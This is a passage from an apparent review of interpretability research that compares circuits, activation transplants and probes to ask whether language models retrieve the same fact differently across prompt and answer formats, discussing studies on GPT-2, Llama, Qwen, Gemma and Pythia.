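Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from a circuit in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had described in detail. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task has 26 nodes and appears to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

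Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy", so that both names occurred twice. This should make the procedure fail, but the model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. The original circuit had a larger logit difference than the whole model (2.72 compared with 2.12), and the gap grew when "Mary" occurred three times (3.17 compared with 1.23).

The circuit did so well because of how researchers test circuits. They replace everything outside the circuit with averages, and in this circuit only John's second mention connects to the heads that detect repeated names. Those heads get no information about Mary's repetition, which leads the circuit to the right answer. A circuit from one format can therefore appear to work in another even though the full model doesn't solve the problem that way.

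Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. Both circuits had the same 26 nodes and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 more connections for the first variant and 20 more for the second. The IoU between connections was therefore 92% and 85%, and containment was 100% for both. Two random selections of 26 from GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads would share about five, so sharing all 26 is far above chance.

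Some of the overlap was guaranteed because the researchers built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one. But a separate search across all the model's heads found the same heads. The new circuits restored about 77% of the full model's logit difference, so other components may also contribute. The model didn't need to recall any facts, since both names were in the prompt.

A circuit can also miss the reasons for a model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the original 26-node circuit on prompts where GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name. Under the usual test, the circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its errors. When they restored some attention heads the circuit had left out, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors on new prompts, with little loss on the right answers.

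The gap was smaller on lettered science questions, where a circuit with 1% of Gemma 2's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of this gap arises because wrong answers tend to beat the alternatives by a narrow margin, so any small change can reverse them. In some other cases, comparing right and wrong answers with equal margins shrank or eliminated the gap.

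This is a problem because the facts that could best separate the three hypotheses are those that a model gets right in one format and wrong in another. A circuit for the failing format may leave out whatever caused the failure. It could then look very similar to the circuit for the successful format, which would wrongly suggest that the two formats work the same way.

### The same sum in digits and in words

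de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, avoided some of these problems in a comparison of arithmetic in digits and in words. They studied 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. To find the units that mattered, they compared each problem with a version that had the opposite sign, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. A unit that behaves identically in both cases gets a score of zero, which removes many general-purpose parts that zeroing would pick up. They also used the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, so the method still describes what the model did when it was wrong.

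For each format, de Varda and colleagues kept the top 1% of MLP units and compared them with the top 1% for digits.

| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the digits circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

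Two random selections of 1% would have an IoU of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is about 14 times what chance would produce. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The Italian correlation was 0.47, which could have been due to chance.

The pattern also held for individual problems. Models almost always failed a word problem that barely engaged the digits circuit, but engaging the circuit didn't guarantee success. To check that the circuit's units affected the answer, de Varda and colleagues patched the units' activations from the original problem into the version with the opposite sign. Patching worked best on the problems that the models tended to solve, and this link was much weaker for random units.

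Accuracy is normally much higher with digits, so the circuits might have differed because the digit circuit came from correct answers and the others mostly from wrong ones. To rule this out, de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate in every format. The circuit from each format then predicted success in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. This is what they would expect if all the formats used a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. It resembles format-dependent access, except that the model computes a result instead of recalling a fact.

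The low overlap may partly reflect differences in the answer tokens. De Varda and colleagues measured only MLP units at the last token before the model answers. The next token would be "66" for a sum in digits, but the answer to the same sum in words would normally be "sixty-six". Units that prepare these different tokens would lower the overlap even if the arithmetic were identical. De Varda and colleagues also stress that shared units don't prove that the model carries out the same computation for both formats.

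### Shared heads that do different jobs

Whether two formats appear to use the same components also depends on which components researchers count. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that state a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that show examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The researchers looked for attention heads whose outputs, read through the logit lens, name the task rather than the answer. On prompts that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. Earlier studies looked at another kind of head that also represents the task and found that the two styles used mostly different ones.

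A shared head may also have different effects in different prompts. Head 25 in layer 16 of this model promotes words for "cities" when the task is to name a capital and words for "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer, so it would count as shared even though the two tasks require unrelated facts. Similarly, nearly the same heads write the letter in multiple choice whether the question comes before or after the options, although the model evaluates the options differently.

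Different components can also perform the same function. Examples are backup heads and the second sequence of layers that Hochman and colleagues found. Two formats could therefore use mostly different components and still draw on a single stored fact.

To test whether the shared heads did the same thing in both styles of prompt, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations for each style and inserted them into a bare prompt, "Japan:". Activations from both styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, while activations from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of a task's performance, so these heads can't be the only way the model represents a task.

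Yang and colleagues also found that prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and activated them less strongly. When they increased the heads' activity in failing prompts, some answers became correct, and more of the heads that retrieve facts promoted the right answer. This supports the suggestion, based on Chughtai and colleagues' work, that two formats can disagree because one expresses the relation too weakly, even if both use the same heads.

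### Computing a sum and checking it

The clearest case of two formats using different parts of a model involves verification. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions, and asked them to judge whether each solution was valid. A solution might end with "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples".

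Bertolazzi and colleagues first compared the circuits for detecting errors in the sum and errors in the final answer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, these circuits had 245 and 53 connections and shared 49. Containment is therefore 0.92, which they report as evidence of a single mechanism, but IoU is only 0.20. Containment is the better guide here because the 49 shared connections alone restored about 79% of the original behaviour for errors in the sum and 83% for errors in the final answer.

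The circuits rely on attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These heads compare the digits of the equation's result with those of the final answer, but don't check the arithmetic. When the same wrong number appeared in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"), Qwen 2.5 1.5B judged only 12.4% of the test cases correctly, although it always gave the right result when it had to complete the equation itself. Replacing the activations of six consistency heads with ones from a prompt where the numbers disagreed made the model detect many more of these errors.

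The components that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers. A probe could read the correct result from the residual stream only in those layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the residual stream from layer 22, where the result was available, back into layer 1 at the next token. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the errors the model could already detect.

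So the model can compute the right answer and still approve a wrong one, because the check runs before the answer is ready. This doesn't fit any of the three hypotheses neatly, although the model doesn't need a second store of arithmetic for verification. The patch supplied the result at the point where the check could use it, so the repair doesn't show that the model would check the sum by itself if it had more layers.

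Models may not have the same weakness when they verify stored facts. Their middle layers can't compare "16" with a sum that only later layers compute, but early MLPs add stored attributes to a name well before those layers. When a model processes "Bobby Paterson helped to start Love and Money", its middle layers could already have the information needed to check the claim.

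## Moving activations from one format to another

Some researchers patch activations from one format (the donor run) into another (the recipient run) and see whether the answer changes, because counting shared components can't settle whether the two formats retrieve a fact in the same way.

### What a transplant can carry

Suppose a model completes the sentence about Love and Money correctly but picks the wrong letter in the multiple-choice version. Copying an activation from the completion into the multiple-choice prompt could transfer any of three things. The first is the request, meaning which fact to look up, and the model would then still have to retrieve Bobby Paterson. The second is the retrieved fact, which later layers could match to option A. The third is the finished output, which would make the model write "Bobby" instead of "A". If both formats required the name, all three would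 produce the same correct answer, so a correct answer would not show which one had been transferred.

In *Look Before You Leap* (2023), Variengien and Winsor moved a request from one prompt to another. They took the residual stream in the middle layers from a donor prompt, which asked a question about one text, and inserted it into a recipient prompt, which asked a different question about another text. The model answered the donor's question using the recipient's text, and gave that answer more than 80% of the normalised probability. In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with patches in late layers, which copy the donor's output.

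Control experiments help to tell these cases apart.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A donor run about another fact | Whether the activation carries something specific to the fact or something general, such as the request |
| A random vector of the same length | Whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| The reverse transplant, from the failing format into the successful one | Whether the successful format needs its own activation |
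| The same patch at another token | Whether the position matters |

The first control, which uses activations from a different question, is the most useful for studying recall. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) explains that, in written reasoning, these activations should hurt performance if they carry details specific to one problem, but should still help if they carry something reusable.

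Inserting a random vector can also succeed surprisingly often. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took activations from a step-by-step answer and inserted them into a prompt that asked Llama 3.1 8B for the answer alone. Replacing the direction of the inserted vector with noise lowered the success rate from 100% to 20.7%, so about a fifth of the successes may have needed no information from the step-by-step answer.

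Transplanting a name's activations can raise the scores of words associated with that name without making the model recall the fact in question. Chen, Yu and colleagues asked about the software SLIB, replaced its name with JDeveloper, and recorded how this changed the activations halfway through the network. They then added that change to the activations for a different question about SLIB. If the second question asks for the developer, the model should shift towards "Oracle Corporation", which develops JDeveloper, and away from "Java", the language JDeveloper is written in. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the transplant's error was 49% lower than that of a prediction of no change. But the transplant mostly reproduced a shift that the two questions had in common, such as a shift towards Oracle in both, and did not reliably move the model towards the right answer for each question.

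A failed transplant is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a transplant succeeds and the controls do not produce the same effect, the result shows only that the recipient can use the donor's activation. A failure has many possible causes. The activation may depend on vectors at other positions that were not moved, as Hochman and colleagues found when they supplied only the finished vector for a subject. It may also conflict with the rest of the prompt, which would explain why Wong and colleagues sometimes restored less by replacing a whole vector than by changing one direction in it.

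Later layers can also compensate for an early patch. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) inserted activations from a sentiment task into MMLU questions, and the model still chose one of the MMLU options after patches in early layers. Prompt formatting can also affect the result. In Chen, Yu and colleagues' experiments, transplants in Gemma-2-2B removed 22% of the error when the prompt lacked the model's usual start-of-text token, and 58–68% in later tests that restored it.

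### A capital the model has learned but can't produce

Jang and colleagues ran the clearest transplant experiment on recall. They taught the models the facts, so they knew which forms of request each fact had appeared in. Most of their tests used invented country-capital pairs and Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters.

Training had two stages. In the first, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same facts in five forms: the statement, a line such as "Capital of A: B", a question, a dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, each written as a statement and repeated about eleven times. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts as statements and in several forms that had not appeared in either stage.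 The table gives the share of capitals that each copy produced exactly, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

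The copy that had seen only statements had learned the new capitals but could not produce them after most of the unfamiliar requests. Its score on "- Capital of X:" stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new facts, but changing the colon to "is" raised it to 0.948. The other copy had learned something about requests that didn't depend on the facts used to teach it. When the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, average accuracy on the two "capital of X:" forms was still 0.681, compared with 0.012 when the first stage contained only statements. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, the average was 0.944.

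Jang and colleagues then transplanted the vector at the last token of the request, which they call the context state. In the copy trained only on statements, they ran "- Capital of X:" and replaced its context state with the one from "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. The reverse transplant lowered accuracy on the statement form from 0.997 to 0.023. Replacing the state of this one token was therefore enough to restore or prevent recall, depending on the direction of the transplant.

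They also used donor prompts that could not have supplied the right capital. These are the results for the list form, by the layer where they inserted the state.

| Donor | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the same country | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.779 |
| The capital of another country | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.701 |
| The currency of a country | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| The population of a country | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.735 |
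| "The weather today is" | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.018 |
| A random vector of the same length | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A context state from a question about another country's currency doesn't contain the capital of X, so the model must have retrieved the capital after the transplant. The donor's own answer doesn't transfer, probably because the last position has not yet extracted an answer from the country's name at layer 4 of 24. At layer 0, the transplant amounts to replacing the colon with the word "is". It does more in later layers, since the state from "The weather today is", a prompt that ends in the same word, no longer works at layer 6.

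The random vector is a weaker control than it looks. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.603 on the list form without any intervention, and replacing the last token's vector with a random one reduced this to zero. The replacement evidently destroys the information in the original vector, so it's not surprising that it also fails to repair Pythia's performance.

Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect in any layer tested. This suggests the list form goes wrong at the end of the prompt rather than while the model processes the name. But the study's appendix describes donor vectors only from the end of the prompt. If Jang and colleagues inserted those over the name, the patch would have erased the country, and its failure would be little evidence of where the list form goes wrong.

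Much of the effect comes from a single direction in the context state, which they calculated from two prompts that don't mention capitals:

u = average over X of [h("The value of X is") − h("The value of X:")]

Here h is the vector at the last token. Adding u, suitably scaled, to the failing list form raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921. Adding the full difference between the successful and failing states with u removed gave an accuracy of only 0.010. The direction also transferred between subjects. On capitals, the direction from the birth-year experiments scored 0.910, compared with 0.921 for the capitals direction. On birth years, the capitals direction scored 0.969, compared with 0.971 for the birth-year direction.

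These results favour format-dependent access over the other two hypotheses. If retrieval were shared, the fault would lie in the output mapping, but both requests call for the same output, the name of the capital. As training went on, the failing model ranked the right capital first among 2,000 candidates for nearly every statement but almost none of the list requests, so it was not merely beginning its answer with the wrong kind of word. Separate stored copies are also unlikely, because the new facts appeared in only one form, yet the copy of the model trained on five forms could still retrieve them through a list request it had never seen.

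The experiment doesn't rule out separate routes to one stored fact. A colon and an "is" might trigger different computations in the later layers, only one of which had learned to retrieve the new capitals, and the transplant might switch the model from one to the other. Jang and colleagues also didn't test whether the failing runs contained any trace of the capital.

In a further experiment, they changed the context state during learning. The model read the same statements about new capitals as before, but they shifted the vector at the token before each capital towards the vector that other forms of request produce. They then tested the model without any intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift, was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after normal training and 0.100 after random shifts. The state at that token during learning therefore seems to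 become part of what the model later needs to retrieve the fact.

It is less clear how far this applies to facts from ordinary pretraining, which may appear in many forms. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered most list requests, and the reverse transplant lowered its accuracy on statements only from 0.999 to 0.550. When Jang and colleagues removed u from the full difference between its states, the rest still raised list accuracy to 0.944, so the model seems to have more than one way to respond to a list request. All the requests also ask for the name of the answer, so the results may not extend to lettered questions or true/false judgements, which differ from statements by much more than a colon.

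### Late patches and finished answers

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, transplanted activations between more varied prompts. They collected 2,592 facts, such as that Aagje Deken's native language was Dutch, and 1,819 maths problems. For each, they wrote a standard question and versions that changed its wording, format, context or language. They then ran a changed version and, one layer at a time, replaced the vector at its last token with the one from the standard question. As a control, they used the vector from the standard question for a different item of the same type, such as another person's native language.

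| Depth of the patch | Correct answers, same item | Correct answers, different item | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% of the layers | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Last quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that late layers carry item-specific information that helps recover the answer. They wanted to know which layers to use to measure how stable a model's representation of a fact is, and the result supports their choice of the last quarter. It is much weaker evidence about whether different prompts share a retrieval process.

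A patch after the very last layer would copy the donor's output. It would succeed even if the two prompts had retrieved the fact from separate stores, as long as both required the same words. The control results fit this explanation. A late vector from a question about a French speaker would make the model answer "French" and so lower the share of correct answers, which fell from about a third to almost nothing. In early layers, by contrast, Jang and colleagues found that a state from another fact worked almost as well as one from the same fact, because the model still had to retrieve the fact.

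The earlier rows are harder to interpret. At 40–50% depth, 36% of the answers were still correct with a vector from the wrong item, perhaps because later layers retrieved the fact again from the subject. But the model may have answered some of these questions correctly without any patch, and we can't tell without the success rate for unpatched prompts. The gap of 0.30 at 50–75% depth could reflect a retrieved fact that the model had not yet turned into an output. But the model may already have formed its answer by then, since in Rana's open questions Llama-3.1-8B's answer was often readable just under halfway through the network.

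A vector from a late layer can contain information beyond the answer given in the run it was taken from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes transplanting vectors from step-by-step answers into prompts that ask for only the answer, at layers including 27, 29 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B. Only some of the vectors led the model to the right answer, and some of these came from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. However, the vectors come from the middle of a written solution, so they may contain results that the model worked out in the text and would not have had when answering directly.

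Moving an activation into a prompt that expresses the answer differently would help show whether the activation carries the fact or the finished output. Chen, Yu and colleagues cite a study of translation prompts in which a transplanted concept came out in the recipient prompt's language. A similar test for answer formats would insert a vector from a completion into a lettered question and check whether the model gives the right letter. Shi and colleagues use versions of a question that all have the same answer, and they report one success rate across changes of wording, format, context and language rather than a separate rate for format.

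### From a rating to a yes or no

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used recipients that required a different output. They studied models that grade text, a common way to evaluate other models' answers, and compared a rating from 1 to 5 with a label such as "Yes" or "No". In one example, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (A middling score and a "No" don't contradict each other outright.)

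The researchers tested five models on five tasks: judging grammar, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, comparing the meaning of two sentences, rating how helpful a response is, and rating how positive a review is. For each task, they traced one circuit for the rating and one for the label. They call the components in both circuits the Latent Evaluator and those in only one circuit Task Formatters. On their account, the Latent Evaluator forms a judgement and the Task Formatters turn it into a number or a word, so inconsistent answers come from the Task Formatters. This account applies the shared retrieval view of output mapping to judgement.

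The locations of the components only partly fit this account. Of the 17 attention heads in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three are shared, nine serve only the rating and five serve only the label. The shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of the network. Some of the supposed formatters are much earlier, in layers 6 to 20, and move information about the sentence. These look more like separate ways of processing the sentence than parts of an output stage, although the two circuits also share MLPs in earlier layers.

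To check that the shared components weren't simply necessary for everything, Feldhus and colleagues set those components' outputs to zero and tested the models' knowledge. They compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random components. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU's clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared components and to about 20% without the random ones. On a set of true/false claims, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84% without the shared components but fell to 48% without the random ones. Gemma-3-12B was the main exception. Its accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 79% to 18% without the shared components, but only to about 56% without the random ones.

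Feldhus and colleagues conclude that in the other four models the shared components are specialised for judgement. But causing less damage than random removals is a low standard when those nearly destroy the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the shared components reduced recall in sentence completion from 44.7% to 4.7%, only slightly above the 3.4% left after random removals. The ablation that destroyed the models' judgement also used a different method. It replaced activations with those from an item that deserved the opposite verdict, which would be expected to disrupt the rating.

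The main experiment transplanted the shared components' activations from a rating prompt into a label prompt. The item in the rating prompt had received a high rating, while the item in the label prompt would normally get a negative label. The table shows how often the transplant changed that label to positive.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
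| Grammar | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Positive review | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

\* 26 pairs of items or fewer.

The successes in Qwen2.5-7B are informative because the donor prompt required a number, but the recipient answered with a word such as "Yes" or "Entailment" and never with "5". The transplant must have carried something other than the finished rating, and the later layers could turn that information into a label. Feldhus and colleagues transplanted activations into these prompts only from highly rated items, so the experiment lacks a useful control. If a transplant from a poorly rated item also produced "Yes", the effect would come from the rating format and not from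 the judgement.

The failures are more common, and Feldhus and colleagues attribute them to the formatters. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another involves three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. In Gemma-3-27B, the logit lens showed that the late format-specific components supported the strongest label only about 2.7 times as much as the weakest, compared with 19 times for the yes/no question about similarity. They argue that a transplanted judgement is divided among the three labels, so none dominates. For reviews and helpfulness, they suggest that formatters become more selective in larger models.

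The number of labels doesn't explain much of the table. With the same three labels, Qwen2.5-7B changed its label in 99.1% of cases and Gemma-3-27B in 0.7%. Gemma-3-27B never changed its answer on grammar, which needs only a yes or no, and Qwen2.5-14B kept its answer in 95% of the similarity pairs. Saying that larger models have more selective formatters mostly restates the low rates.

Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transplant could also mean that the shared components represent the judgement differently in each format. To address this, they took the average difference in activations between good and bad items on one task and added it to the activations on another. When Qwen2.5-7B was rating whether one sentence followed from another, adding the difference for grammar raised its average rating from 2.75 to 4.94. This is good evidence that different tasks share a direction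 for "good", but both prompts asked for a rating, so it doesn't show that different answer formats share that direction.

The same intervention largely failed between formats. Adding a direction taken from yes/no judgements of similarity was expected to raise similarity ratings, but the average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and barely changed in Gemma-3-27B, from 3.71 to 3.70. It rose noticeably only in Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.04 to 3.47. The paper attributes this to a formatter that can't turn a category into a point on a scale.

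Transplanting the whole set of activations from a label prompt into a rating prompt did little better, changing the rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of cases for all but two combinations of model and task. Feldhus and colleagues had predicted this, because the model would have to turn the judgement into one of five competing numbers. But the direction for grammar easily made the model answer 5.

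Separate computation explains these results at least as well as a fragile formatter does. The same components may take part in both formats but encode a rating and a yes/no verdict along different directions. That would explain why transfers between tasks succeeded and transfers between formats failed. It would not explain why transfers from ratings to labels worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B, since the two encodings must be compatible at least for transfers that way. The explanation may differ between models. The amount transplanted may differ too. In the knowledge tests, Feldhus and colleagues removed ten shared components from Qwen2.5-7B and three from Gemma-3-27B. If the transplants involved similar sets, they replaced much more of the smaller model.

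These experiments test judgement more than recall, since a model can compare two sentences about a boy and a lake without retrieving any stored fact. The knowledge tests are more relevant to answer formats. When Feldhus and colleagues removed only the three shared attention heads from Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on MMLU's clinical questions fell from 79% to 63%, but recall in sentence completion hardly changed, from 60.3% to 60.0%. Removing the shared MLPs as well reduced recall to 49.7%, compared with about 63% after random removals. The heads therefore seem to help the model choose among given answers, while some of the MLPs also help it retrieve facts. This is consistent with both formats sharing a retrieval process and multiple choice adding a step for comparing options, although the two tests used different facts.

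## Reading the answer from activations across formats

A transplant succeeds only if the model can use the inserted activation when processing the receiving prompt. Probing is a less demanding test, because the probe only has to extract the answer from the activation. If a model represents an answer the same way in several formats, a probe trained on one format should also work on the others. It might also find the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

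After "Which bassist helped to start Love and Money?", an answer probe predicts the name Bobby Paterson, or at least the right option from a list. A truth probe classifies a complete claim, such as "Bobby Paterson helped to start Love and Money", as true or false. Only an answer probe gives direct evidence about whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. With a truth probe, the prompt already contains the answer, and a model could represent "true" identically in two formats while retrieving the facts in different ways.

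### Probes that beat the model's own choice

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same activation, at the last token before the model answers. The knowledge probe learned to predict the officially correct option, and the prediction probe learned to predict the option the model chose. The table shows how often two models chose correctly and how many percentage points more accurate the knowledge probe was.

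| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
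| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

Park and colleagues call the difference a knowledge–prediction gap and conclude that models encode correct answers that they fail to output. But the gap almost disappears on the questions that depend most on stored facts. Where the gap is large, the probe may have learned patterns in the benchmark's correct answers. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer. Llama chose that option in 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%. A probe can learn from labelled examples that this option is often right, regardless of what knowledge the model contains. TruthfulQA may reward cautious answers in a similar way.

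The MMLU results are more informative about recall. Llama got 45% of the science and technology questions wrong, and the knowledge probe, which was trained to predict the correct answers, did hardly any better. It agreed with the model's choice on 91% of the questions, so it was apparently detecting mainly that choice in the activation. If Llama often had the right option at the last token and then wrote the wrong letter, the probe should have been clearly more accurate than the model. Most of these errors therefore probably arise earlier, when the model retrieves facts or compares options, although a linear probe could miss information that isn't encoded linearly. The best attention head that Tulchinskii and colleagues found in the same model was also only 3.4 points ahead of the model's output on MMLU.

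Park and colleagues also compared the directions that the two probes read. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and together these vectors span a small subspace of the residual stream. On the three benchmarks with the least agreement, the average angle between the two subspaces was 60–80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the later ones, close to the 88.7° between random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe tended to disagree with the model more when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 in Llama and 0.619 in Qwen, though the Qwen result could be due to chance. Some of this correlation is built in, because a knowledge probe that mostly copies the model's choice will agree with the model, and its vectors will point in much the same directions as the prediction probe's.

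To close the gap, the team changed the activation h just enough for the prediction probe to give the scores that the knowledge probe had given:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

Here W holds the prediction probe's weights, k is the knowledge probe's score, and p is the prediction probe's score. With tuned settings that amplify k, this correction raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe reached 80.1%. These gains show that the prediction probe's directions influence the answer, but not that the model already had the knowledge, because the correction passes on whatever the knowledge probe learned from the labels.

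The team then applied the same correction to open questions in Qwen, using probes trained only on multiple choice. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on BBQ and fell slightly on GSM8K. They take this as a sign that the correction acts on features both formats use. But an open question has no second option for the correction to favour. If the small gain is real, it more likely comes from a general shift, perhaps towards more cautious answers, than from an answer the two formats share.

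### Recognising a god and naming one

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) found a much larger gap in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore, such as "the supreme sky god", and identified the figure who fills each role in ten mythologies. They then tested 18 open models in three ways.

| Test | What the prompt gives | What the test requires | Average accuracy |
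|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" | A classifier predicts the mythology from the activations at the name | 0.79 |
| Selection | The mythology, the role and ten names | The model chooses the right name | 0.67 |
| Generation | The mythology and the role | The model produces the name | 0.26 |

Guessing would score about 0.10 on the first two tests. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions and lose them only when producing an answer.

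The probe can't support this conclusion, because its prompt contains the name. It shows that a model can get from "Zeus" to Greek mythology, whereas generation requires it to get from Greek mythology and a role to "Zeus". Calderon and colleagues found that models often get a fact right in one direction but not the other. Names from one culture also look alike, and a classifier given only the letters in the names scored 0.60. The probe also doesn't set an upper limit on a model's knowledge, since selection was more accurate than the probe in five of the 18 models. In Gemma-4-31B, for example, the probe scored 0.69 and selection 0.95.

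Selection and generation make a better comparison, since both start from the mythology and the role. In selection, every option fits the role, so the model has to use culture to tell them apart. Phi-4 scored 0.86 on selection and 0.31 on generation. But a model can select by checking each name's culture in turn, so it may never recall the name from the description. The probe also tested this direction, from name to culture.

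Two other findings suggest weak recall. In logit lens readings, the right name's first token was almost never the top candidate until the last 12% of the layers. And when a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five wrong answers began with the same word in only 1.1% of cases. If a more famous god's name were overriding a name the model had retrieved, the wrong answers should match more often.

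The language of the question also affected which names the models could produce. Success on one wording predicted success on another much better when both were in the same language (an average correlation of 0.57) than when one was in English and the other in the culture's own language (0.29). Counting a name as known if the model produced it in either language gave a score 8 percentage points higher than the better language alone. This resembles format-dependent access, but the models could also have learned separate associations in each language.

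A fairer probe would look for the name after the model has read only the description. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) did this with 200 everyday objects and three small models. After a description and the words "This object is called", the activation resembled the activation for the right name more than chance would predict, compared with ten other names of similar familiarity. This held for all three models and every type of description. But inserting the activation into a prompt that asked the model to put it into words gave near-chance results. Replacing one activation halfway through the network also had little effect, while copying the activations of the whole description had a clearer effect.

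The study also separately examined objects that a model failed to name but could match to the right description. For these, it measured only whether a description and its paraphrase produced similar activations, and the results differed between models. It therefore does not show whether the name was present in the activations when naming failed.

### Right answers that come second

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the correct answer in runs where the model answered incorrectly. They gave eight models with one to eight billion parameters open questions about people, books and other subjects, and examined the activation just before the first word of the answer. They tested whether the correct first token was readable in the middle layers and whether it had the highest final logit among ordinary words. They call the logit difference between this token and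 its strongest rival the selection margin.

Ruscio and Thompson read the activations with the logit lens, a form of the tuned lens and a trained probe, and they also trained a control probe on random labels. They counted the right token as readable if its highest score between 40% and 90% of the network's depth exceeded the scores of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other people's birthplaces. With all three methods, the right token was readable in a substantial fraction of the failures. The wrong answer that the model gave need not have been among those other answers, so the right token may never have scored above it.

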